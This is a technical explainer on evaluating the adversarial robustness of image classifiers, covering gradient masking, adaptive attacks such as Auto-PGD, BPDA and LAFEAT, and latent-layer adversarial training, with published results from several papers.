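A fixed step size has to be guessed in advance. Steps of ε/100 move a pixel at most half the permitted distance after 50 steps, while very large steps make the search jump back and forth across the peaks of the loss. Auto-PGD avoids the guess by shrinking its steps during the search.

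Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 models, using the same budget. With the cross-entropy loss, the best fixed-step version left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%, and Auto-PGD left 54.00%. With the logits ratio loss, the figures were 50.47% and 48.53%. The better schedule lowered average robust accuracy by about one or two points, and the better loss lowered it by about four or five.

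Auto-PGD did worse than fixed-step PGD mainly on models where the best fixed step size was 2ε. Steps that large make PGD close to a random search, so their success is a hint that the local gradient is misleading.

Stopping too early has the same effect as taking steps that are too small. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, point to two defences whose original tests used only 7 and 10 PGD steps. They propose treating a search as unfinished if its last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss. They also found a bug in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. The code returned the last image of the search even when only an earlier one had fooled the model.

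Adding steps to the attack remains a common test. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) raised the number of steps from 10 to 500 and found that the accuracy of two rival training methods, MART and UIAT, fell sharply. Its own method held up better, but even a long search can still miss adversarial examples if the loss is misleading.

### Restarts and target classes

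Testers often repeat a search from several random starting points in case the first run stalls. Targeting different wrong classes usually works better, because an untargeted margin attack moves toward whichever wrong class currently scores highest, even if the boundary with another class is easier to reach.

Croce and Hein compared five random restarts of the untargeted attack with one targeted run for each of nine classes. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet, the targeted version of Auto-PGD reduced accuracy further on 35 of 36 models. The difference was 1.75 points for Madry and colleagues' model, but another model's accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted one. The nine targeted runs took 900 steps per image, compared with 500 for the five restarts, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. On handwritten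 digits, the untargeted restarts mostly did better.

More restarts eventually stop helping. AutoAttack lowered the published accuracy of every model but one, which had already been tested with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. That test left the model with 52.81% accuracy, and AutoAttack left it with 52.84% using a fraction of the computation.

### Randomness in the model

Some defences randomly resize the image, add noise to it or switch off random neurons. The gradient at the same image then changes from one random draw to the next, so a step that raises the loss under one draw may lower it under another.

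Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attack the average loss over the random draws instead. Since the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, the attacker computes several gradients at each step and takes their mean:

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_r\left[L(f_r(x), y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f_{r_j}(x), y)$$

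Expectation over transformation averages gradients over the random choices $r$. Averaging $n$ gradients reduces the noise by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$, so 20 gradients reduce it by a factor of about 4.5 and 100 by a factor of 10.

Athalye and colleagues tested a defence that randomly rescaled and padded each ImageNet picture. Its designers had said that attacking many of the possible random patterns at once was computationally impossible, and the classifier kept 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack. Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over the random patterns and reduced accuracy to zero.

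AutoAttack has a separate version for randomised models, which averages 20 gradients per step. In Croce and Hein's tests, every randomised defence had lower accuracy against this version than its published figure, in one case by 37.7 points. Testers have to select this version themselves, and it leaves out Square Attack by default.

### Jagged surfaces and missing gradients

If the loss surface is full of small spikes, or flat with sudden jumps, the gradient at one point gives little information about where the loss is high nearby. In the k-winners-take-all model, for example, each layer keeps only its largest activations, so a small change in the image can switch a neuron on or off and make the output jump. Square Attack reduced this model's accuracy to 20.44%, far lower than any gradient attack did. With more queries and ten restarts, it reduced accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images,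 so AutoAttack's estimate of 18.50% was also too high.

Other defences insert a step that has no useful gradient. Thermometer encoding replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Most small changes in brightness leave the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero.

Athalye and colleagues' fix, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), leaves the model as it is for classification but replaces the non-differentiable step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For thermometer encoding, a ramp replaces each jump from zero to one. For a step that returns nearly the image it received, such as JPEG compression, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the step returned the image unchanged.

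Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a published accuracy of 80%. BPDA reduced this to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved alone. The study that reported this result examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference. Seven depended on gradient masking, and the study's attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

### The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence

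A more recent case combines several of these problems. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, built a classifier that needs no adversarial training. It receives four versions of each picture at different resolutions, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. Small classifiers attached to several inner layers each make a prediction, because an attack on the final output leaves most earlier layers still predicting the original class. An operation called CrossMax then combines the predictions:

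1. In each layer's list of scores, subtract the highest score, so every layer's favourite class gets 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
3. For each class, output the third-highest of the layers' scores.

A single fooled layer can't decide the result, but the last step also disrupts the gradient. Suppose four layers give the class "dog" the scores 0, −1, −2 and −3, and the output is the third-highest, −2. If an attacker raises the third layer's score by 1.5, it becomes −0.5 and passes the second layer's score. The output is now the second layer's −1, so the gradient depends on the second layer instead of the third.

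Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under the version of AutoAttack for randomised models. The CIFAR-10 figure was measured on only 128 images. They thought masking was unlikely, partly because attacks on the model produced images people could recognise as the target class, which is typical of robust models.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found strong signs of gradient masking before they designed a new attack. They plotted the loss around an image and saw large spikes. Fixing the defense's random choices removed the spikes but left a pronounced local minimum.

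They also ran a unit test for attacks from *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022). The tester draws random points well inside the ε-ball around one test image and others on its boundary, then replaces only the model's last layer with a new one trained to tell the two groups apart. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every boundary point drawn is an adversarial example for the modified model, because it lies within the limit and gets a different label from the original image. An attack that finds none has missed examples that are known to exist. The original evaluation of the ensemble defence passed this test only 60% of the time.

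Zhang and colleagues then trained the defence with its official code and attacked 100 images from each dataset, repeating every attack ten times. In each half of the table, a plus sign means the attack keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
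| + transfer from a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + averaged gradients | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more steps, more averaging, margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Auto-PGD with transfer and averaged gradients | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| + larger limit early in the search | 15.3% | 16.0% |
| + 1,000 steps in total | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Best of both attacks on each image | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Plain PGD beat AutoAttack, probably because 500 steps average out some of the randomness. The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a simple mean during the search, then testing the resulting adversarial examples on the full defence. If CrossMax had made the model more robust, those examples should have failed. The last improvements to PGD used up to 400 steps and averaged up to 100 gradients at each. The Auto-PGD runs began the search with a limit of 3ε, then used 2ε and finally ε, so the final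 images were within the usual limit.

With 100 images, the sampling error at these accuracies is about three points, so the difference between 10.9% and 13.8% could be due to chance. The fall from 61.8% is far too large to be explained that way.

Zhang and colleagues report that AutoAttack succeeded on 52% of CIFAR-100 images and their own adaptive attack on over 85%. These rates include images that the model misclassified even without an attack. Of the images the model originally classified correctly, AutoAttack caused it to misclassify about 25%, and the adaptive attack 79%.

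The first version of this evaluation was wrong because it ran several attacks in a row and measured the pixel limit for each from the previous attack's output instead of from the original image. After $k$ stages, a pixel's value could have changed by up to $k \cdot 8/255$, and some changes were ten times larger than allowed. Fort found the error. In the corrected version, one program saves the attacked images and a separate one checks them against the originals and the unmodified defence.

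The corrected figures don't cover two versions of the defence that Zhang and colleagues did not attack, although both use CrossMax. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 72% for one, a combination of three models that they had not released, and 78% for the other, which had some adversarial training.

### Masking in adversarially trained models

Adversarial training can itself produce masked gradients. TRADES, a widely used variant, trains on the loss

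$$L(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\left(f(x), f(x')\right)$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predicted probabilities on the altered image differ from those on the clean one. The weight β sets how much this difference matters. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100 with identical settings and different random seeds. In a normal run, accuracy was 24.4% under ten PGD steps and 20.3% under AutoAttack. In an unstable one, it was 28.7% under PGD but only 10.4% under AutoAttack, and Square Attack alone brought it down to 12.2%.

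A run counted as unstable if its PGD accuracy was at least eight points higher than its accuracy under Square Attack. At a learning rate of 0.1, all 30 runs with β = 1 were unstable. With β = 3, all ten runs were unstable at a batch size of 128, seven of ten at 256 and none at 512. With β = 6, one of 30 runs was unstable. Instability was rarer on CIFAR-10, where one of six runs was unstable at β = 1 and none at the higher values.

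Li and colleagues suggest that the network overfits to the attack it trains on. In unstable runs, its accuracy on attacked training images sometimes rose above its accuracy on clean ones. Researchers often keep the version of the model with the highest PGD accuracy during training, which makes the problem worse because masking raises PGD accuracy.

A better warning comes from the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC:

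$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x')\|_1 - \langle x' - x,\ \nabla_x L(x')\rangle$$

The first term is the most a linear loss with this gradient could increase between the original image and the edge of the ball. The second is the part of that increase the attack has already achieved. A large difference between the two means the search ended far from where its gradient pointed. When FOSC passed a threshold, Li and colleagues added random noise to the first ten batches of the next epoch. The repaired runs averaged 24.5% under PGD and 20.0% under AutoAttack, almost the same as normal runs.

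### A front end that resists gradient attacks

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, produced much stronger masking in a network with no random or non-differentiable parts. They put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier, froze the classifier, and trained the denoiser on adversarial examples for at most one epoch at a tiny learning rate. The denoiser's output is nearly identical to its input.

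On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with this front end had 91% accuracy on clean images, 88% under 50-step PGD, and 75% under AutoAttack's gradient attacks. Square Attack cut its accuracy to 1%, and PGD cut it to zero when the attackers computed gradients as if the front end weren't there.

Square Attack would therefore expose this model's weakness in a standard AutoAttack run. Boytsov and colleagues evaded Square Attack by combining three such models and choosing one at random for each query. When the classifiers behind the front ends were also adversarially trained at 2/255, the ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack's gradient attacks and Square Attack together. Adversarial examples built on the classifiers without their front ends reduced its accuracy to 18.2%.

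RobustBench doesn't accept randomised models, so that ensemble could not enter the leaderboard. But the masking also affected a single model with no randomness, whose classifier was adversarially trained at 8/255, and RobustBench's exclusions would not rule that model out. Its accuracy was 60.8% under AutoAttack but 43.6% on the transferred examples, so AutoAttack overestimated its robustness by about 17 points.

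### Telling masking from real robustness

Several cheap checks look for results that a competent attack should never produce. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- a one-step attack beats an attack with many steps
- a black-box attack beats a white-box attack
- an attack with no pixel limit fails on some images
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradients miss
- a larger limit doesn't raise the success rate

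Each is good evidence that something is wrong with the attack. Their absence is much weaker evidence that the attack is good.

Random sampling is the least informative attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testers, recommends trying at least 10,000 noise patterns per image. But random noise is such a weak attack that even an ordinary, fragile model can resist it.

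The black-box comparison exposed the problem in the k-winners-take-all model, the unstable TRADES runs and the single front-end model. It nearly missed it in the randomised ensemble, where Square Attack lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points after the gradient attacks had finished. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) found that SPSA, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs, was weaker than PGD on all but one type of model, and concluded from this that the others had no masking. That conclusion is too strong because the study mostly used 16 samples to estimate each gradient, and SPSA may have been weaker only because its estimates were poor.

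Raising the pixel limit can reveal a failing attack, because every classifier must fail once the attacker can replace the whole image. The front-end models failed this check because they kept some accuracy under gradient attacks even with no effective limit. The ensemble defence had misleading gradients within 8/255, even though it seemed to pass the check when unbounded attacks turned blank images into recognisable pictures of the target class. Recognisable perturbations are therefore also poor evidence of robustness.

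FOSC can raise a false alarm or miss a problem, depending on the cause. It detects a search that has stalled on a jagged loss surface, but it equals zero when the gradient is zero, so an attack with a saturated loss appears to be finished. Pintor and colleagues therefore use separate alarms for zero gradients, unstable losses and unfinished searches, and warn that a stronger attack may exist even when no alarm is triggered.

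Zimmermann and colleagues' unit test is more demanding because the tester knows that an adversarial example exists. The original attacks on 11 of 13 published defences failed it. Other researchers had already broken nine of those defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. Failing the test shows that the attack is unreliable, but it doesn't show that the model is fragile. An attack that passes may still miss adversarial examples in the real model, because the test replaces the model's last layer and the examples it plants may be easier to find.

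If an adaptive attack produces a misclassified image and a separate program confirms that the image is within the limit, the model is not robust at that point, whatever the other checks show. A failed adaptive attack only adds to the evidence for robustness, and that evidence is strongest for models that many people have tried to break. Athalye and colleagues could not lower the published accuracy of Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained model, and AutoAttack later lowered it by only three points. In contrast, the ensemble defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 51 points lower under the first correct adaptive attack than under AutoAttack.

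## How fragile the hidden layers of a robust model are

PGD and AutoAttack change pixels to change the final class scores. Adversarial training sets no separate target for any of the dozens of layers in between. Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) tested these layers separately in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* and found them more vulnerable than the network as a whole. Sabour and colleagues had used hidden features to guide an attack in 2016, two years before Madry and colleagues published their form of adversarial training. Kumari's group introduced the idea that robust models have vulnerable hidden layers, and built both an attack and a training method on it.

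### Attacking a network from the middle

Kumari and colleagues split the classifier at layer $i$, so that $h_i(x)$ stands for that layer's activations and $g_i$ for the rest of the network:

$$f(x) = g_i(h_i(x))$$

They then ran PGD on $g_i$ alone, changing the activations directly without using an image.

Such an attack needs its own limit, because activations have no fixed scale on which 8/255 would mean anything. Kumari and colleagues took the limit from ordinary image attacks. They measured how far adversarial images moved the activations and set

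$$\varepsilon_i \propto \operatorname{mean}_x \|h_i(x_{\text{adv}}) - h_i(x)\|_\infty$$

The norm is the largest change in any single activation, and the mean is over the test images. The formula does not specify the constant of proportionality.

In adversarially trained models for MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the inner parts were less accurate under this attack than the whole network was under pixel PGD. Accuracy mostly fell with depth, then recovered somewhat in the last few layers.

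Estimates of the Lipschitz constant also suggest that a robust model's hidden layers are fragile. This constant is the most a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Kumari and colleagues estimated it near each test image by adding noise. For the whole network, the estimate was lower after adversarial training than after ordinary training, but there was no such pattern for the inner parts. Noise rarely points in the direction that changes the output most, so these estimates are probably too low for every network.

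The choice of limit explains part of the result. An image attack moves one activation the furthest and most others less, but the hidden attack may move all of them by the full $\varepsilon_i$. If the constant is 1, then for any image whose activations moved less than average, the hidden limit includes the state that its adversarial image produced. If the pixel attack fooled the network on that image, some permitted hidden change must also fool $g_i$. On those images, the inner part is therefore at least as vulnerable as the whole network, even without the hidden attack's extra freedom.

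### Hidden states that no image produces

A classifier with two pixels shows how much that extra freedom can matter. Let the first layer compute

$$h = (x_1,\; 0.1\,x_2)$$

and let the rest of the network compute the score $h_1 + 10h_2$, choosing the correct class when the score is positive. The image is $(0.5, 0.5)$ and the pixel limit is 0.1.

| | Pixels | Hidden values | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
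| Original image | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.05 | 1.0 |
| Worst permitted image | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.04 | 0.8 |
| Worst hidden change of 0.1 | none | 0.4, −0.05 | −0.1 |

The worst image moves the hidden values by 0.1 and 0.01, so the rule above gives a hidden limit of 0.1. Moving both hidden values by that much makes the score negative, so the second half of the classifier fails the test even though the whole classifier is robust at this image. But a second hidden value of −0.05 would require $x_2 = -0.5$, which is far outside the pixel limit and isn't a valid brightness.

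The Lipschitz constants show the same gap. Measured by the largest change in any one value, the constant is 1 for the first layer, 11 for the second half and 2 for the whole classifier. The constant for the whole classifier can't exceed the product of the other two, which is 11. It is much smaller here because the first layer shrinks the value to which the second half is most sensitive.

For a deep network, the chain rule describes this effect. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the hidden values with respect to the pixels, then

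$$\nabla_x L = J^\top \nabla_h L$$

To first order, an attack on the hidden layer can raise the loss by $\varepsilon_i\|\nabla_h L\|_1$, while a pixel attack can raise it by only $\varepsilon\|J^\top \nabla_h L\|_1$. Adversarial training lowers the second quantity. It can do this by making the later layers less sensitive, or by making the early layers suppress the changes that the later layers are sensitive to, but only the first would make $g_i$ robust.

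Real networks have far more unreachable states than the example. In a WideResNet commonly used on CIFAR-10, the first group of layers outputs 160 channels of 32 by 32 values, or 163,840 activations. An image has only 3,072 values, so the permitted images can cover at most a 3,072-dimensional surface inside a box with 163,840 dimensions. Almost every point in the box is a state that no image produces. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) notes in a footnote that the mappings between layers don't usually cover the whole of the next layer's space, so real inputs can't induce every hidden state.

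The weights and the pixel limit determine the set of images in the ε-ball that the classifier gets wrong. Looking at the hidden layers can't add to this set, but it can help an attack find images in it that a search guided by the final loss has missed. This is useful when that loss is saturated or jagged.

Certification methods use the same asymmetry. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) constructs a slightly larger convex region around all the activations that permitted images can produce. If no point in the region changes the prediction, no adversarial example exists. If some point does change it, the method flags the image, which may still be safe because permitted images may be unable to produce that point.

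In the two-pixel example, a tight region would let the first hidden value range from 0.4 to 0.6 and the second from 0.04 to 0.06. The lowest score in that region is 0.8, which proves the classifier robust. The looser box, which extends 0.1 in each direction, doesn't prove robustness.

In *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*, Balunovic and Vechev (2020) trained a network against an adversary that searches inside such regions. The network reached 78.4% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 60.5% certified robust accuracy, compared with 71.5% and 54.0% for the best concurrent method. The pixel limit was 2/255, a quarter of the usual one.

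### The Latent Attack

Kumari and colleagues also tried to turn the weak interior into an attack on real images. Their Latent Attack picks a harmful hidden state and then looks for an image that produces something close to it:

1. Pass the current image through $h_i$ and record its activations.
2. Run several PGD steps on the activations to raise the final loss, and clip them to the hidden limit. The result is the target state.
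3. Hold the target fixed. Change the pixels in several small steps that reduce the distance between $h_i(x')$ and the target, and clip them to the pixel limit.
4. Start again from the new image, and repeat for a set number of rounds.

On the two-pixel classifier, step 2 picks the target $(0.4, -0.05)$, and step 3 lowers both pixels until they hit the limit at 0.4. The attack ends where PGD would have, with a score of 0.8. The pixel stage can also do worse than PGD. The distance counts every activation equally, so the attack may use up the pixel limit matching activations that hardly affect the class.

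The table compares the attack with PGD on the adversarially trained models. The success rates, calculated from the accuracies, include only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. The perturbation limits are 8/255 on the two CIFAR datasets and 0.3 on MNIST.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under Latent Attack | PGD success | Latent Attack success |
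|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.40% | 92.52% (100 steps) | 90.78% | 6.0% | 7.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.25% | 47.41% (10 steps) | 47.46% | 45.7% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.38% | 23.01% (10 steps) | 22.87% | 61.9% | 62.1% |

Out of 10,000 test images, PGD fools five more than the Latent Attack on CIFAR-10, while the Latent Attack fools 14 more than PGD on CIFAR-100. Both differences are smaller than the effect of running PGD for longer. On nearly identical models, going from 10 steps to 100 lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 points on CIFAR-100. Madry and colleagues' model has almost the same clean accuracy, and AutoAttack lowers its accuracy to 44.04%.

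The gain on MNIST is larger, at 1.7 points. Plain gradient searches do badly on robust digit models, where AutoAttack's random search often beats its targeted gradient attacks. They therefore leave more adversarial examples for an attack that searches the loss surface differently to find.

These results also slightly favour the Latent Attack, because Kumari and colleagues report the layer that worked best on each dataset, which was the first on MNIST and CIFAR-100 and the second on CIFAR-10. If pixel changes could exploit the weakness of the deeper layers, a deeper layer would probably guide the attack best. The early layers' target states are probably easier to approach because those layers are close to the pixels.

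The attack's pseudocode is loosely written and seems to measure the pixel limit from the image at the start of each round, which would let the changes add up beyond the limit over several rounds. With that advantage, the attack should have easily beaten PGD on CIFAR-10, so the experiments probably measured the limit from the original image.

### Training on hidden perturbations

The training method did much better than the attack. Latent adversarial training starts from a model that has already had ordinary adversarial training and continues for a few epochs with the loss

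$$\omega\, L\big(f(x + \delta),\, y\big) + (1 - \omega)\, L\big(g_i(h_i(x) + \delta_i),\, y\big)$$

PGD finds both the pixel change $\delta$ and the hidden change $\delta_i$, and ω sets the balance between them. On CIFAR-10, two epochs of training raised accuracy under PGD-10 from 47.12% to 53.84% and clean accuracy from 87.27% to 87.80%.

Kumari and colleagues compared this with two equally long controls: further ordinary adversarial training, and training with random noise in the hidden layer. The figures are accuracies under the PGD-100 attack.

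| Dataset | Ordinary adversarial training | Random hidden noise | Latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.19% | 46.41% | 53.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.21% | 21.86% | 26.41% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.52% | 53.96% | 59.97% |
| Restricted ImageNet (nine broad classes) | 16.04% | 17.32% | 20.11% |
| MNIST | 92.92% | 92.16% | 93.31% |

Random noise in the hidden layer barely helped, so the benefit comes from choosing the hidden change adversarially. The method for finding that change also has to be reasonably good. CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack reached only 48.83% when a single gradient step replaced PGD in the hidden layer.

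A later AutoAttack evaluation confirmed most of the gain. RobustBench lists the CIFAR-10 model at 49.12% robust accuracy, 3.9 points below the PGD-100 figure but 5.1 points above Madry and colleagues' model. That lead is about three quarters of the one measured with PGD-100, although Madry's model is only a close stand-in for the original baseline. The component attacks showed no sign of gradient masking, since the three gradient attacks reduced accuracy to between 49.15% and 51.80%, and random search only to 58.20%. The model is still nearly 25 points behind the current leader, which had far more data and a much larger network.

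It may seem odd that training on states that no image produces should help against images. Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, give a reason. If the hidden change is one step of size $\eta_i$ along the sign of the gradient, it adds approximately

$$\eta_i\,\|\nabla_{h_i} L\|_1$$

to the loss. Training therefore penalises large gradients at the hidden layer. By the chain rule, smaller hidden gradients tend to mean smaller pixel gradients, unless the early layers start to amplify changes more. The hidden perturbations act as a penalty on sensitivity, so they don't have to correspond to real images.

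Park and Lee used the fragility of hidden layers to reduce the computation needed for training. Training on one-step pixel attacks is fast, but the network often collapses: it still resists the one-step attack but loses all its robustness to attacks with more steps. Their method perturbs the pixels and two early layers at once. All the gradients come from the same backward pass, so the hidden perturbations add almost no computation. They tested a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with pixel perturbations of up to 8/255.

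| What training perturbs | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, one step | 87.42% | 0.00% | 101 minutes |
| Pixels and two early layers, one step | 85.91% | 44.62% | 105 minutes |
| Pixels and two deeper layers, one step | 84.60% | 0.00% | not reported |
| Pixels and all four layers, one step | 81.41% | 43.58% | not reported |
| Pixels, seven PGD steps | 84.86% | 48.65% | 383 minutes |

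The early-layer version has four points lower robust accuracy than PGD training but takes about a quarter of the time. Perturbing only deeper layers didn't prevent the collapse. Kumari and colleagues got their best CIFAR-10 result from a deeper layer, the eleventh, but they started with an already robust model and kept a multi-step pixel attack in the loss.

Later work has mostly dropped the pixel limit. Casper and colleagues perturb the hidden layers in the hope of fixing failures that nobody has found yet, and state that they aren't defending against an attacker who can reach those layers. They planted eight trojans (secret triggers that force a wrong answer) in an ImageNet ResNet-50, then trained it on clean data for one epoch with pixel perturbations, hidden-layer perturbations or random hidden-layer noise. To keep the activations plausible, they clipped them to the range seen in the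 current batch. This stops any single activation from taking an extreme value, but the combination may still be one that no image produces.

The tests covered the triggers and 18 kinds of attack, leaving out PGD and its one-step version. At every level of clean accuracy, the most robust model was one trained on hidden perturbations. Training on hidden perturbations improved the area under the curve of clean against robust accuracy by 68% more than training on pixel perturbations did. Training on pixel perturbations made most models more vulnerable to these other attacks. None of these results is a robust accuracy under the usual pixel limit, so they can't be compared with the AutoAttack figures above.

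Researchers now also use the method on language models, where the input consists of discrete tokens that an attacker can't change by small amounts. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes it in nearly the same terms as Kumari's group, with the hidden states of a chosen layer in place of the pixels.

### When the layers disagree

An attack on pixels changes every layer's activations, but its effect on the class predicted from those activations differs between layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan measured this on a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. They froze the network and trained a linear probe for each layer, which is a single-layer classifier that predicts the class from that layer's activations. Then they attacked the network's final output on 128 images, aiming at a chosen wrong class with the perturbation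 limited to 8/255.

The attack changed the final prediction, say from dog to car, but most of the probes still predicted the true class. Their accuracy fell only slightly until the last few layers, and the probability of the attacker's class rose only in those layers.

This result is compatible with the finding that inner layers are fragile, because the attack's loss depended only on the final output and the attack was therefore not optimised to fool the probes. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan aimed pixel attacks at a single probe instead, that probe's accuracy fell to zero. Attacks on early layers left the middle and late ones mostly intact, and the damage from attacks on middle or late layers was similarly confined. Inner layers that are not targeted can therefore keep the right answer, but an attacker can remove this protection by targeting several layers together, as the adaptive attack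 on the ensemble defence showed.

Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2024), in *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE*, found a similar pattern with a different measure. They projected the activations of clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images onto a two-dimensional map. They counted an attacked image as overlapping its original if it lay closer to the original than any clean image of another class did. In an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 attacked at 8/255, nearly all attacked images overlapped their originals in the first layers, but the share dropped almost to zero after the first block of the last of the three groups of layers. In a second network, designed by an evolutionary algorithm, the share dropped sharply at an early layer, returned almost to 1 and then fell to zero near the end. Such maps distort distances, so the exact layer at which the images separate is uncertain.

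None of these three networks had adversarial training. In *Explaining Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks from Clustering Effect Perspective*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested four ResNet-18s that did. For each layer, they averaged the activations of the training images in each class, then assigned each test image to the class with the nearest average. Under PGD-100, the accuracy of this rule in the deep layers came close to the network's own, so those layers and the output largely agreed.

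They then repeated the test with the attack from *LAFEAT* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2021), which uses hidden features to guide its pixel changes. The nearest-average rule did better under this attack than under PGD at every stage, but the network's own accuracy was 0.9 to 4.3 points lower. In the last convolutional layer of the model they examined, the attack also moved the activations a shorter distance on average than PGD did. A large shift in the hidden layers is therefore a poor sign of a strong attack. A strong attack shifts the activations in directions that the remaining layers are sensitive to, and in these models part of the shift PGD produced was evidently in directions that mattered less.

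Jin and colleagues concluded that ordinary adversarial training rarely shows the network this kind of example. Their training method searches for pixel changes that raise the loss while moving the hidden layers as little as possible:

$$\max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; L(f(x'), y) - \frac{\Lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|h_i(x') - h_i(x)\|_2$$

Here $n$ is the number of layers included. The weight Λ varies at random during training, so the network trains on both PGD-like examples and examples that barely change its hidden activations. A second penalty pulls each image's activations towards the average for its class. Unlike latent adversarial training, the method uses only hidden states that permitted images produce.

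| CIFAR-10 model | Training | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under hidden-feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD | 38.02% | 37.05% |
| ResNet-18 | Jin and colleagues' method | 42.52% | 43.08% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | PGD | 44.24% | 41.71% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Jin and colleagues' method | 44.10% | 43.75% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | AWP, which also perturbs the weights | 50.14% | 48.61% |
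| WideResNet-28-10 | Both methods combined | 51.44% | 54.70% |

Each attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lower figure in each row is the one to compare. Using that figure, the method gains 5.5 points on the small network and 2.0 on the large one. Adding it to AWP gains 2.8 points, less than half of the 6.1 measured with the hidden-feature attack alone.

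## Attacking hidden layers and the output together

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the Latent Attack did about as well as PGD, which is all Kumari and colleagues claimed. It changes the pixels, within the usual limit, to try to reproduce a chosen state of one hidden layer. In LAFEAT, which Yu and colleagues presented in 2021, the attacker trains a small classifier on a hidden layer, then changes the pixels so that both that classifier and the full network misclassify the image, rather than to reach a target state. LAFEAT keeps the same pixel limit, so its results are directly comparable with AutoAttack's.

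The idea came from an experiment on seven published defences whose accuracy PGD had barely reduced, including the level-set model. Yu and colleagues attacked each network one residual block, or group of layers, at a time. For each block, they ran 100 PGD steps against a classifier trained on its features, ignoring the network's own output. Many of the resulting images also fooled the whole network, even when the attacked block was an early one. Adversarial examples therefore existed within the limit, but PGD had failed to find them by following the gradient of the final loss.

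### How LAFEAT works

The full attack has six steps:

1. Freeze the network and train a small classifier on each residual block. The classifier averages each channel over all positions in the image and applies one linear layer to the averages. Only the new weights change.
2. Choose a block. The attacker can try each one in turn, giving it the same weight as the output. In most models the second-to-last block works best, so the attacker can usually skip this search.
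3. Compute two sets of class scores for the current image, one from the network's output and one from the classifier on the chosen block.
4. Divide each set by its own margin, which is the correct class's lead over the best wrong class, and mix the two using a weight β.
5. Move the pixels to raise the cross-entropy loss of the mixed scores, clip them to the limit, and repeat with smaller and smaller steps.
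6. If the image still resists, start again with another value of β or aim at a particular wrong class.

Let $s$ be the output scores and $h_l(x')$ the activations of the chosen block. The small classifier computes the scores

$$r = W\,\mathrm{pool}(h_l(x')) + b$$

and the margin of a set of scores is

$$\sigma(s) = s_y - \max_{i \neq y} s_i$$

The attack maximises

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad z = (1-\beta)\,\frac{s}{\sigma(s)} + \beta\,\frac{r}{\sigma(r)}$$

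With β = 0, this is an ordinary attack on the output. The paper's pseudocode attaches β to the output instead, but the version here matches the paper's plots of β. In principle, the attacker could include every block, each with its own weight. Yu and colleagues use one block because searching over all the weights would take too much computation.

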